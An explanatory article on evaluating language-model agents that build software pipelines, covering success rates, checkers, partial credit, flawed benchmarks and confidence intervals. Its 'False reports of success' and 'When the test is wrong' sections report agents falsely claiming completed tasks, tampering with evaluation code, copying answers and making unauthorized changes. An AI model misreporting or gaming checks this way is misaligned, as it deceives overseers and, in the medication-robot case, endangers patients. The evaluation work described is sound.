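# Evaluating language-model agents that build software pipelines: success rate, time to result and comparison with experts

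## What is being evaluated when an agent assembles a pipeline?

A software pipeline is a set of programs joined so that the output of one becomes the input of another. For most of the history of computing, people who knew the available programs built each pipeline by hand, choosing the programs, putting them in order and setting their options. A language-model agent can now do that work. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and uses the outcome to choose the next one. It receives a goal and a set of existing software components, also called tools, and must build and run a working pipeline without human help. Evaluating such an agent means finding out how reliably it succeeds, how long it takes, and how its decisions compare with an expert's.

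One of the most common pipelines in genomics finds the places where an individual's DNA differs from the standard genome of its species. It is a convenient example because it is short and produces a list that a program can compare with a known answer.

### From DNA reads to a list of variants

*Basics*, the tutorial for Snakemake, a popular program that runs pipelines, explains that sequencing cuts DNA into millions of small pieces and produces a short sequence, or read, from each. The next step is to work out where each read belongs in the genome. A position where the individual differs from the reference genome is a variant. Some variants are harmless and some cause disease. Finding them is a statistical problem because some apparent variants are only sequencing errors.

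The usual pipeline has five stages. A stage is one function within the pipeline, whichever component performs it.

1. Aligning finds the place in the reference genome where each read fits best.
2. Sorting puts the aligned reads in order of their position.
3. Indexing builds a lookup file, so that later programs can jump straight to any position.
4. Pileup summarizes the reads at each position.
5. Calling decides which positions carry a variant.

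*Twelve years of SAMtools and BCFtools* (Danecek, Bonfield and colleagues, 2021) describes the pileup as a vertical slice across all the reads that cover a position. The program uses this slice to compute how well the data fit each possible genotype, the pair of DNA letters the individual may carry there. The calling program then picks the most likely genotype and, if it differs from the reference, adds the position to the list.

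Drawn as a directed graph, with an arrow for every file that passes from one stage to another, the pipeline looks like this:

```
reads ──────► align ──► sort ──┬────────────► pileup ──► call ──► variants
                ▲              │               ▲  ▲
                │              └──► index ─────┘  │
reference ──────┴─────────────────────────────────┘
```

The pileup takes the sorted reads, their index and the reference genome as inputs. No arrow leads back to an earlier stage, so the graph is acyclic. With several individuals, the first three stages run once for each, and the branches meet at the pileup. Experts still build pipelines this way. For example, *SwarmGenomics*, a whole-genome pipeline from 2026, has the same stages in the same order.

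### The agent's loop

Programs called workflow managers, such as Snakemake and Nextflow, can run a graph like this reproducibly and at scale, and *BaseCamp* (2026) treats execution as a solved problem once somebody has specified the pipeline and its parameters. An agent takes over that specification. *Agentic genomics* (Corpas, Guio and Fatumo, 2026) offers a practical way to distinguish an agent from a workflow manager, which is to disturb an intermediate result, for instance by making one program return an unexpected error, and see whether the system changes its strategy. An agent can try something else, while a workflow manager can follow only the branches that its developer wrote in advance.

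An experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory shows the loop in practice. Sochat and Milroy (2026), in *Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows*, gave an agent the goal of variant calling, read-only input data, and a catalog of Snakemake wrappers, each of which packages a single step. The agent began by inspecting the data, listing the wrappers and reading the descriptions of those that seemed relevant.

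The agent then had to choose components, and there are more options than the diagram suggests. *An Integrated Genomics Workflow Tool* (2025) uses simulated reads to compare 26 workflows built from interchangeable parts, with four ways of aligning reads and five variant callers. A component's description does not always accurately reflect what it can do. In *Automated Composition of Agents*, Yuan, Pahwa and colleagues (2025) therefore had their agent try each candidate on small test questions before accepting it, and weigh its usefulness against its price. In one experiment the components were themselves agents, more than 100 of them, and selection by testing raised the success rate from 37% to 87%. The percentages are dated because the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has long been superseded, but a newer model would still face misleading descriptions because they are in the catalog.

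After choosing a program, the agent has to set its parameters. The Galaxy Training Network's *Variant Calling Workflow* (2022) works through the same example with *E. coli*. Because this bacterium has one copy of its genome, where humans have two, the person running the calling program has to set the ploidy option to 1. An agent that chose the right program but set ploidy to 2 would make it look for two letters at each position instead of one.

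Connecting the components can also introduce errors. For example, aligned reads can be sorted by position or by read name, and different programs need different orders, even though the file type is the same.

Sochat and Milroy's agent added one step at a time, ran it and looked at the outcome before adding the next. When a step failed, the surrounding software removed the step and its output, and the agent tried again. The loop ended when the agent reached the goal or ran out of attempts. Corpas and colleagues give an illustrative example of a repair in which an aligner rejects an index because the format is incompatible, and the agent diagnoses the error, rebuilds the index and resumes. They don't report how often this works.

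### Choices, pipeline and result

An evaluator can look at the agent's choices, the pipeline it built, or the result the pipeline produced. In practice, one of these can easily be good while another is bad, even though good choices ought to lead to a good pipeline and a good pipeline ought to produce a good result.

An agent can pick exactly the programs an expert would pick and still build a broken pipeline, for example by sorting the reads by name when the pileup needs them in order of position. That failure is likely to be noticed. Corpas and colleagues describe a worse one. Two versions of the human reference genome, GRCh37 and GRCh38, are in common use, and they number positions differently. If the agent chains programs that default to different versions, the pipeline can run to the end and produce a correctly formatted file with the variants in the wrong places.

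A correctly connected pipeline can also give a partly poor result. In *An Integrated Genomics Workflow Tool*, the standard pairing of the aligner bwa mem with the caller bcftools had an F1 score of 97.32 out of 100 on single-letter variants but 14.33 on indels, which are short insertions and deletions. F1 combines the share of reported variants that are real with the share of real variants that the pipeline found. The pipeline is therefore a fine choice for finding single-letter variants but nearly useless for finding indels. The overall score of 86.11 hides this weakness because the simulated samples each held about 1,880 single-letter variants and only about 300 indels.

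The opposite case, a clumsy pipeline with a good result, is probably more common. Aligners write their output in a text format called SAM, and many people convert it to the compressed BAM format before sorting it. Danecek and colleagues, who maintain the sorting program, point out that this conversion is rarely necessary and regret that so many online tutorials still include it. The Galaxy and Snakemake tutorials both do. An agent that has picked up the habit adds a needless step but produces the same list of variants.

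An agent can even return a good result without building a pipeline. If somebody had already published the variants for this individual, an agent with internet access could download the list and submit it. The list would be correct, but there would be no pipeline to run on the next individual's data.

### What the evaluator has to fix in advance

A *task* is one goal together with its inputs, the available components and a test of success. For example, the goal "Find the variants in these reads" becomes a task when the evaluator adds the reads, the reference genome, the catalog of programs and a rule for accepting the answer. A *run* is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Evaluators repeat runs because language models can behave differently each time, so a single run is weak evidence of how well the agent performs.

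The *harness* is the software around the model that passes it observations, executes its actions and enforces limits. In the Livermore experiment, the harness automatically removed failed steps. Another harness might have left files from a failed step in the working directory, where they could cause problems for the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and its harness together. It calls a run a "trial" and uses "evaluation harness" for the separate software that hands out the tasks, records the steps and adds up the scores.

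The *checker* is the program, person or model that decides whether a run succeeded. Anthropic calls it a "grader". For variant calling, it can be a short program that compares two lists. The checker must examine the outcome itself, not the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. A useful standard for the task itself, from the same guide, is that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes.

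A *reference pipeline* is one that an expert wrote or approved, against which the evaluator compares the agent's pipeline. The evaluator can use its output as the answer key, as Sochat and Milroy did. Their agent matched the expert's list exactly in 18 of the 19 runs that produced a list. The evaluator can also compare the agent's stages with those of the reference pipeline, which is stricter and more debatable.

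With these in place, the measures fall into three families.

| Family | Question | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Success | How often does a run end in a valid result? | In how many of 20 runs does the list of variants pass the checker? |
| Time | How long does a valid result take? | How many minutes pass between handing over the reads and having a list that passes? |
| Agreement with an expert | How closely do the agent's choices match an expert's at each stage? | Did the agent align, sort, index, pile up and call, in a workable order and with comparable programs? |

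Time here includes the agent's searching, its failed attempts and its repairs, and is therefore different from the running speed of the finished pipeline.

Practitioners disagree about how much weight the last family deserves. Anthropic's engineers found that checking for a particular sequence of steps makes tests brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test designers had not thought of. They advise grading what the agent produced. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, two Google engineers, Mullen and Gunderman (2026), raise the opposite complaint, that developers see an end-to-end score move by a few points and have no idea why. Both complaints are fair, and they conflict only if a single number has to both grade the run and explain the result. A run should not fail only because it departs from the expert's stages, but when runs do fail, a record of the choices at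 each stage is the quickest way to find out where.

### Where the problem came from

Computer scientists worked on automatic software assembly long before language models could attempt it. In the early 2000s the components were web services, programs that other programs call over the internet, and the usual example was a travel planner that combined flight, hotel and car rental bookings. Several companies might offer each service at different prices and levels of quality. *Quality Driven Web Services Composition* (Zeng, Benatallah and colleagues, 2003) proposed judging a combination by five criteria: price, duration, reputation, reliability and availability.

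Each criterion is combined across services in a different way. Prices are added, while availabilities are multiplied, so three services that are each up 99% of the time give a combination that is up about 97% of the time (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.970). The total duration is that of the slowest path through the graph. In one of their examples, two paths take 37 and 62 seconds, so the whole takes 62 seconds. Reliability was the share of past calls that a service had answered correctly within its promised time, which is close to an agent's success rate. However, a person still drew the graph, as if someone had laid out the five stages of variant calling and left only the choice of programs open. The method of Zeng and colleagues chose the services for the whole graph together, looking for the best combination within overall limits set by the user, such as a total budget. In their experiments,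 this gave better results than choosing each service separately.

Other researchers automated the graph as well. *A Survey of Automated Web Service Composition Methods* (Rao and Su, 2005) collected the early attempts and observed that most were inspired by AI planning and by research on workflows between companies. From 2005 an annual contest, the Web Service Challenge, compared the systems. *The Web Service Challenge* (Bleul, Weise and Geihs, 2008) set out the rules of the 2008 round. Each system received a catalog of services whose inputs and outputs carried labels from a common taxonomy, and a request of the form "given these inputs, produce these outputs". A service could join the chain once the request or the earlier services supplied everything it needed. The contest timed each system from the query to the arrival of the complete answer. A system could earn 6 points for using the fewest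 services, 6 for the fewest execution steps and up to 6 for speed. The first two goals could conflict. One test set had a solution with 37 services in 17 steps and another with 46 services in 7 steps, because more of them ran in parallel.

The challenge's strict checker used only the labels to confirm that the proposed chain was executable and delivered every requested output. A pipeline that mixed two versions of the human genome would have passed if both were labeled "human reference genome".

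Labels of that kind also took a lot of work, since somebody had to write them for every service. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Services Computing*, trace the limits of older agent systems to their hand-crafted knowledge and rigid planning, and credit language models with overcoming many of them. A language model can work from ordinary documentation, but it may produce a different pipeline each time it receives the same request, a problem deterministic planners did not have.

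Evaluations of language-model planners still use the older measures. HSC-Bench's *Service Composition*, a current benchmark, lists these planners alongside genetic algorithms and compares them all on response time, cost, throughput, availability and reliability. These measures describe the finished workflow, but not how long the planner took to find it or whether it would find the same one again.

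## When does a run count as a success?

An evaluator who gives an agent the same variant-calling task 20 times can truthfully report several success rates, because a run can succeed in some respects and fail in others. The numbers in this table are invented, and each row adds a condition to the row above it.

| Condition | Runs that pass | Rate | What went wrong in the runs lost here |
|---|---|---|---|
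| The pipeline runs to the end without an error | 18 of 20 | 90% | Two pipelines crashed and the agent gave up |
| It produces a list of variants in the right format | 17 of 20 | 85% | One pipeline wrote an empty file |
| The list is correct | 13 of 20 | 65% | Three used the wrong version of the reference genome and one used the wrong ploidy |
| Nothing else changed | 12 of 20 | 60% | One overwrote the original reads |
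| No person helped | 10 of 20 | 50% | A person restarted one agent and told another which genome to use |

The rate in the second row is the *completion rate*, the share of all runs that end with an output of the required kind, right or wrong. The *success rate* is the share of all runs that end with a result the checker accepts as valid. It can't be higher than the rate in the third row. The evaluator has to state whether "valid" also includes the last two conditions, which it should if the agent is supposed to work unattended.

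The gap between completion and success varies a lot. Nearly every list of variants that Sochat and Milroy's agent produced was right. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found wider gaps in *Process-Reward Tactic Evolution for Long-Horizon Bioinformatics Workflows*, when they tested several agents on BioAgent Bench, a set of ten bioinformatics tasks. A simple agent that alternated between reasoning and acting reached a final result on nine tasks, but only two results matched the expected ones. Another agent, built on a system called Biomni, had a similar completion rate (all ten tasks) but matched the expected results on eight, four times as many.

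Unwanted changes are easy to miss when the agent has also done the requested work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures them with 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes that the user authorized. In a typical violation, the agent replies to a customer as asked but also comments on a linked internal ticket. Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorized change. That figure includes 45 deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should ask a question before changing anything. On the 156 clear requests, the rate was 4.1%, which is the better guide to a well-specified pipeline task. Models with similar success rates can differ greatly in how often they make unauthorized changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each met the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% of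 its runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

### Exact comparison and numerical tolerance

The simplest checker compares the agent's output with a stored answer, character by character. If the stored answer is right, this checker never accepts a wrong output, but it rejects correct outputs that differ in form, such as a correct list of variants in a different order. Programmers usually deal with this by converting both answers to a standard form before comparing them.

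Comparing only a summary of the output causes the opposite problem, because wrong outputs can pass. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the checkers of six agent benchmarks by giving them answers known to be right or wrong. In the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, the checker for one data-processing task compared five totals and ignored which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to an output that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Another checker, for a task about finding genes whose activity differs between samples, did not penalize false positives. A variant-calling checker with the same flaw would accept a list that named every position in the genome. The F1 score avoids this because false positives lower it.

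Numerical results often differ slightly between correct runs, so many checkers allow a tolerance. If the expected value is *r* and the tolerance is *t*, the checker accepts any answer *x* for which

|*x* − *r*| ≤ *t* × |*r*|

A check with an expected value of 200 and a tolerance of 5% accepts anything from 190 to 210. The tolerance needs to be narrow enough to catch real errors but wide enough to pass good work. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites CORE-Bench, where overly strict limits on numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy. A sensible way to choose the tolerance is to run the reference pipeline several times and see how much its output varies.

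### Comparing the system before and after

In some tasks, the result is the new state of a system rather than a file that a checker can compare with an answer. The agent may have to move documents, update records or schedule meetings. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) presents a benchmark of 224 such tasks, using working copies of the interfaces of the office services Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar.

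Every run of a task starts from an identical copy of the service. The harness saves all the tables in the service's database just before the agent starts and again when it finishes, then lists the entries the agent added, deleted or modified. The task's designers have written assertions about what this list should contain.

In one task, the agent must find two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the misfiled copy, and tag the remaining copy "Latin_America" if it mentions Argentina. One assertion requires the deleted entries to include the misfiled copy, and the other requires the updated entries to include the remaining copy with its new tag. The agent may search for the files in any way.

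Agent-Diff also has a rule about everything else in the database. Every difference must either match an assertion or involve a field on a list of harmless changes, such as the time of the last update. If there is any other difference, the task scores zero, even if the agent did everything it was asked to do. A run therefore passes only if

- all the assertions hold, and
- no difference is left unexplained.

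The same method would work for a genomics pipeline. The evaluator would record the contents of the agent's storage before and after the run, expect a new list of variants, allow temporary files, and fail any run that altered the original reads.

A before-and-after comparison shows only the net effect, so it might find nothing wrong if an agent deleted a file and then restored an identical copy. *Task Success Is Not Enough* avoids this by checking every successful change in the record of the agent's actions against the authorized list. A before-and-after comparison can also wrongly reject a run because of a harmless change that nobody thought to put on the list.

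Tasks whose correct outcome is no change are harder to score. Zhang and colleagues examined 146 tasks from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of customer-service agents, and found that 24 had a reference solution that changed nothing in the database. On 23 of those, the checker required only that the database be unchanged, so an agent that did nothing got full marks.

### Rubrics and model judges

A written report or a figure may have too many acceptable versions to store. An expert can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria, and a person or a language model then checks whether the output meets each one. Expert judgment can also catch faults that automatic tests miss. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass the tests of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark.

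Model judges are much cheaper than experts, but they make some surprising mistakes. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, has a single model judge that compares each answer with a list of factual claims. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 500 tasks, with these results:

- When the answer was the reference claims word for word, the judge failed to give full marks on 25 tasks.
- When the answer was a correct paraphrase, it rejected 47.
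- When it received the same answer twice, it changed its verdict on 72 tasks, although its randomness setting was at zero.
- Its instructions allowed numerical errors of up to 5%, but it rejected values that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted values that were 6% off on 40.

A line of ordinary code would have applied the 5% limit correctly every time, so it makes sense to have code check whatever it can and to use the judge only for the rest.

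Another option is to have a language model write the checking program, as the Veritas system does. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Veritas's checkers were too strict and accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, whereas most of the official checkers erred more often by accepting wrong answers. The experiment used GLM-5.2, and a stronger model might do better. Anyone who uses a generated checker should at least confirm that it accepts the reference solution.

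### All-or-nothing grading and weighted scores

So far we have treated each run as either a pass or a fail. Many benchmarks give partial credit instead, and the resulting score can be mistaken for a success rate.

BioWorkflow Bench, which Yang and colleagues introduced, is a good example. Its 35 test tasks ask an agent to build and run an analysis on Galaxy, a platform for biological data analysis. Each task gets one score for workflow completion, meaning how far the agent built and executed the requested pipeline, and another for biological correctness, meaning how well the outputs match the intended analysis. Both go from 0 to 1, and the final score is

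Final = 0.6 × Workflow + 0.4 × Biology

Suppose an agent builds the whole pipeline and runs it without an error, but uses the wrong reference genome, so that none of the biological results are right. Its score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. An agent that did this on all ten tasks in a set would produce no usable analyses, yet it would average 0.6, the same as an agent that got six tasks completely right and scored zero on the other four.

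The published results show a milder form of this. On the five smallest tasks, two agents, GEPA and PRTE, had the same biology score of 0.698. GEPA used a single set of instructions that had been improved automatically during training, while PRTE looked up procedures saved from earlier runs. GEPA's final score was higher (0.842 against 0.775) only because its workflow score was higher (0.938 against 0.827), so its lead is not evidence that its analyses were more accurate.

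Over all 35 tasks, PRTE was slightly ahead, with 0.501 against 0.495. Yang and colleagues compared eight agents, but only these two ran the full test. The scores for the other six are estimates.

Averaging more than two measures can also hide failure. The simple agent that was right on two of the ten BioAgent Bench tasks scored 0.65 overall, because the benchmark averages three measures: the share of correct results (0.2), the share of tasks that reached any result (0.9) and the average share of steps completed (0.86).

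Pysklo and colleagues report a pass rate and a weighted score for Agent-Diff. The pass rate gives no partial credit for a task, while the weighted score is the number of assertions satisfied across all tasks divided by the total number of assertions. If an agent satisfies both assertions of a short task and 8 of the 10 assertions of a long one, its pass rate is 50% and its weighted score is 10/12, or 83%. If it also deleted an unrelated file during the long task, it would lose all credit for that task, so its weighted score would fall to 2/12, or 17%, while its pass rate would stay at 50%.

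Weighted score and pass rate can rank agents differently. Grok 4.1 Fast had a slightly higher weighted score than Gemini 3 Flash (74.9 against 73.8) but passed only 52% of tasks, compared with 67% for Gemini. Gemini is therefore the better choice for someone who needs finished work.

On tasks so hard that almost no run succeeds, partial credit still shows which agents get further. But the success rate should come from all-or-nothing grading, with the component scores reported beside it.

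### False reports of success

An agent's own account of a run is the least trustworthy way to check whether it succeeded. Kim, Windle and colleagues (2026) tested agents that controlled a robot in an empty hospital room (*VLM-based multi-agent architecture for multifunctional robotic health attendant (RHA)*). The robot had to find a medication bottle, pick it up, put it on a table near the bed and tell the patient. This took 19 calls to software components for navigation, vision, arm movement and speech. The agent received written instructions for each of the six phases, so it had less freedom than an agent that designs its own pipeline. Each of three models made ten attempts.

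| Model | Complete successes | False reports of success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9 of 10 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 6 of 10 | 4 |

All five failed runs ended with the agent reporting that the delivery had succeeded. GPT-5.4 mini skipped the approach to the table and opened the gripper too early. The smaller Qwen model stopped in the third phase, before the robot had picked up the bottle. If the researchers had relied on the agents' reports, all three models would have scored ten out of ten.

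The harness made this possible because it ended a run whenever the model replied without calling a component, and treated that reply as normal completion. It didn't check the steps the agent had taken against the instructions. Kim and colleagues suggest keeping a separate record of which phases are complete and blocking any report of success until all are complete. They also argue that when the task is delivering medication, a false report of success is more dangerous than a visible failure, because nobody knows that there is anything to fix.

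Agents can also declare success wrongly in purely digital tasks. In one Agent-Diff run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organize files into a "hub", a Box feature newer than most of the tested models' training data. It tried a different feature, got empty responses, and declared the task complete. The run still counted as a failure because the checker examined the database.

### When the test is wrong

The best-documented case of a faulty agent benchmark is the airline part of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. It has 50 tasks in which an agent talks to a customer simulated by another language model and looks up or changes bookings according to a written policy. The checker compares the final database with the expected one.

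*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Amazon team found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *SABER*), so its main results use only the other 26. Accuracy was significantly higher in every case on those 26 tasks than on the full set. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, as one would expect, because an agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency between runs did not reliably improve.

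Princeton's public leaderboards show roughly how large the change is. Among the 11 agents ranked highest for safety on each leaderboard, accuracy ranged from 32% to 59% in *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)* and from 45% to 83% in *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which covers the 26 sound tasks. The 11 agents may not be exactly the same on both leaderboards.

Kirgis and colleagues separately audited the same 50 tasks and found 25 faulty. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. For example, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price. They also found that, averaged over 13 agents, an agent succeeded in all five runs on 20.8% of the full set and 40.0% of the sound tasks. That amounts to 10.4 of the 50 tasks, of which 10 were sound, so agents almost never passed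 a faulty task in all five runs.

The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, so even careful reviewers may disagree about whether a test is fair. Kirgis and colleagues found suspicious tasks by looking for ones that almost every agent failed, and ones that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones. Both patterns are easy to check for in any benchmark with results from several agents.

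Coding benchmarks have had similar problems. OpenAI reviewed the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, about 28% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59% of them had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. It reported this in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) and recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. By July OpenAI had audited SWE-bench Pro too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

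Checkers can also pass runs in which the agent didn't do the task. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which agents found a benchmark's answers online, copied a fix from a later version of the code they were supposed to repair, or altered the evaluation code so that it reported success. One agent, asked to reproduce a scientific figure, read text files instead of running the scripts it was told to run. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, because the tests ran in an environment that the agent could modify. The checker should run somewhere the agent can't reach, and someone should read the records of at least some of the runs marked successful.

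The effect of checker errors on a success rate is simple to calculate. Let *s* be the true success rate, *a* the share of bad results that the checker accepts, and *b* the share of good results that it rejects. Then

measured rate = *s* × (1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*) × *a*

Suppose an agent's true success rate *s* is 60%, and the checker accepts a share *a* = 15% of wrong results and rejects a share *b* = 10% of correct ones. The measured rate is then 0.54 + 0.06 = 60%. It matches the true rate because the errors cancel out, but one in ten of the accepted results is wrong. Checker errors also make agents look more alike. With the same checker, an agent with a true rate of 90% would measure 82.5% and one with a true rate of 30% would measure 37.5%, so a gap of 60 points would shrink to 45. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*.

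An evaluator can estimate *a* and *b* before testing any agent. Zhang and colleagues do it by giving the checker four kinds of answer:

- the reference solution, which should pass
- no work at all, which should fail
- the reference solution with one step missing or one value slightly wrong, which should fail
- the reference solution with a harmless addition, which should pass

On τ²-bench, the checkers for 89 of the 146 tasks handled all four correctly. Another 33 rejected an agent that did nothing, but they missed about half of the small errors. DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, had the strongest official checkers in the audit, but on 36 of 106 tasks they gave full marks to a correct code change with one block removed.

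### Counting human help

An agent that finishes only because a person stepped in has not shown that it can work alone. But some human help is a normal part of running software. Yang and colleagues clearly limit the help an agent can get. A controller program handles logins, timeouts, unstable servers and resuming interrupted runs, but it does not choose tools, edit the pipeline or supply biological answers.

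These rules extend that idea to the most common cases:

| What happened | How to count the run |
|---|---|
| The agent asked for information that was already in the task materials, and a person answered | Assisted |
| The agent asked about a real ambiguity in the task | Unassisted, if every agent that asks gets the same prepared answer |
| The harness restarted the agent after an outage, under a rule fixed in advance | Unassisted, with the clock still running |
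| A person noticed that the agent was stuck and restarted it | Assisted |
| A person abandoned the run and started a new one | The abandoned run is a failure |
| A person fixed a component during the run | Assisted. If the component was broken for everyone, fix it and repeat the test for all agents |

Counting every question as a failure would reward agents for making changes without asking when a task is ambiguous. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, models did this in 38.8% of runs on the ambiguous tasks, even though they had been instructed to ask. If the agent will have nobody to ask in real use, it is better to remove the ambiguity from the task than to penalize questions.

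People can also help before the run starts. Kim and colleagues added to the robot's command that the bottle was white, because the vision software often couldn't find it otherwise. The comparison between the three models was fair, since they all received the same command, but the results apply to a task that a person had already adjusted until it worked. Evaluators should make such changes on practice tasks, describe them, and keep the setup fixed for the scored runs. *τ²-Bench* let reviewers fix temporary errors by the agent or the simulated customer while verifying the tasks. This is a good way to find faults in a task, but a repaired run shouldn't count toward an agent's success rate.

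Assisted successes are still worth reporting separately. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when it works alone. The assisted and unassisted success rates should both be calculated over all runs. In the invented batch of 20, the agent succeeded alone in 10 runs (50%) and with help in 2 more (10%). Leaving out the 2 assisted runs would raise the unassisted rate to 10 out of 18, or 56%, only because a person had stepped in when the agent was in trouble.

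## How precisely can a success rate be known?

The hypothetical agent in the last section succeeded without help in 10 of its 20 runs. Another 20 runs under the same conditions might easily give 8 successes or 13, so 50% is only an estimate of the agent's underlying success rate. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%.

### The binomial model and the Wilson interval

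The simplest model assumes that every run succeeds with the same probability *p* and that no run affects another. The number of successes in *n* runs then follows a binomial distribution, and the observed rate typically differs from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the standard error. For *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 20, the standard error is 11 percentage points.

The textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, calculated using the observed rate in place of *p*. "95%" means that if many evaluators repeated the experiment, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate. The method works well for thousands of runs but badly for a few dozen, especially when the rate is near 0 or 100%. For 18 successes in 19 runs, it gives an interval of 85% to 105%. For 20 successes in 20 runs, the standard error is zero, so the interval is the single point 100%.

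Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults when they applied the method to a 20-question benchmark in which agents spell words with 26 tools, one for each letter. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate in only 92.5% of their simulations.

A better interval dates from 1927. E. B. Wilson's method keeps every value of *p* for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors, and calculates the standard error from *p* itself instead of from the observed rate. With *s* successes in *n* runs and *z* = 1.96, the two ends of the interval are

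[*s* + *z*²/2 ± *z* × √(*s*(*n* − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4)] / (*n* + *z*²)

The center of Wilson's 95% interval is roughly the success rate the evaluator would get by adding two successes and two failures to the data. The center is therefore pulled toward 50%, and both ends of the interval stay between 0 and 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one for small samples. The "exact" Clopper-Pearson interval is also safe, but usually wider than necessary.

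### Which runs belong in the denominator

Sochat and Milroy reported 18 matches in 19 runs, a rate of 95%. Their agent ran 21 times, but the rate excludes two runs that produced no usable list of variants.

| Runs counted | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| The 19 with a usable list | 18 of 19, or 95% | 75% to 99% |
| All but one suspected connection failure | 18 of 20, or 90% | 70% to 97% |
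| All 21 | 18 of 21, or 86% | 65% to 95% |

Somebody who already has a list from the agent and wants to know whether to trust it needs the first row. The last row is the success rate as defined earlier, and it is the one to use when deciding whether to give the agent the task.

One of the two missing runs produced no output, so it is a failure. The other stopped partway, "likely due to connectivity error", but a likely cause is not quite enough to justify excluding it. An evaluator can legitimately exclude a run when something unrelated to the agent, such as a power cut, stopped it. A good test is whether the evaluator would also have excluded the run if it had succeeded. To pass that test, the evaluator needs a rule written before the runs began and evidence of the cause that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as a network log.

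Even a legitimate exclusion changes the meaning of the result, because the rate then applies only when the connection works, and users have outages too. For this reason, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) counted timeouts and unrecoverable errors as wrong answers in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. The evaluator should therefore report the rate with and without the excluded runs, how many were excluded, and why each one was.

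Whether a success rate includes unfinished runs matters more when there are many of them. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents scientific tasks that required finding a published specialist model and writing the code to run it. In a task on predicting how RNA folds, agents submitted an answer before time ran out in only 62% of runs. The answer scored clearly better than a trivial one in 91% of those runs, or about 56% of all runs.

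Leaving out unfinished runs can also distort comparisons. When Wiedmann and colleagues gave the two smaller of their three main models more time, more runs finished but the average score of the finished runs fell. They suggest that the extra time mostly let agents pursue an unproductive approach until they had something to submit. An evaluator who saw only the scores might conclude that the extra time made the agents worse, even though it let some runs finish that would otherwise have produced nothing.

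Once an agent is in everyday use, there may be no denominator for its success rate. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that calculating a failure rate requires a record of exposure, such as the number of task-hours or tool calls, as well as a count of failures. Three wrong lists of variants in a month would be alarming if the agent had run 5 times, but not if it had run 5,000 times.

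### What a perfect record shows

Suppose an agent succeeds in all 20 of its runs. If its true failure rate is *f*, the probability of such a record is (1 − *f*)²⁰. This is 36% for a failure rate of 5%, and 12% for a failure rate of 10%, so neither would be a great surprise. The probability falls to 5% when *f* is about 14%, and that value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For *n* successes in *n* runs, the bound is

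1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

or roughly 3/*n*. (Wilson's interval gives a slightly higher bound of 16% because it leaves half of its 5% for errors in the other direction.)

Ruling out rare failures takes a lot of runs:

| To show that the failure rate is below | Runs needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 14% | 20 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single failure raises the number of runs needed, for example from 59 to 93 to show a failure rate below 5%. Sochat and Milroy acknowledge that their 21 runs are too few to claim they have seen the rare failures.

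These bounds also assume that the agent stays the same. Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts whenever the prompt, model, tools or workflow changes, because the old evidence may no longer apply. If an agent's model changes every few months, it may be hard to collect 2,995 runs before the next change.

### Repeated runs of the same tasks

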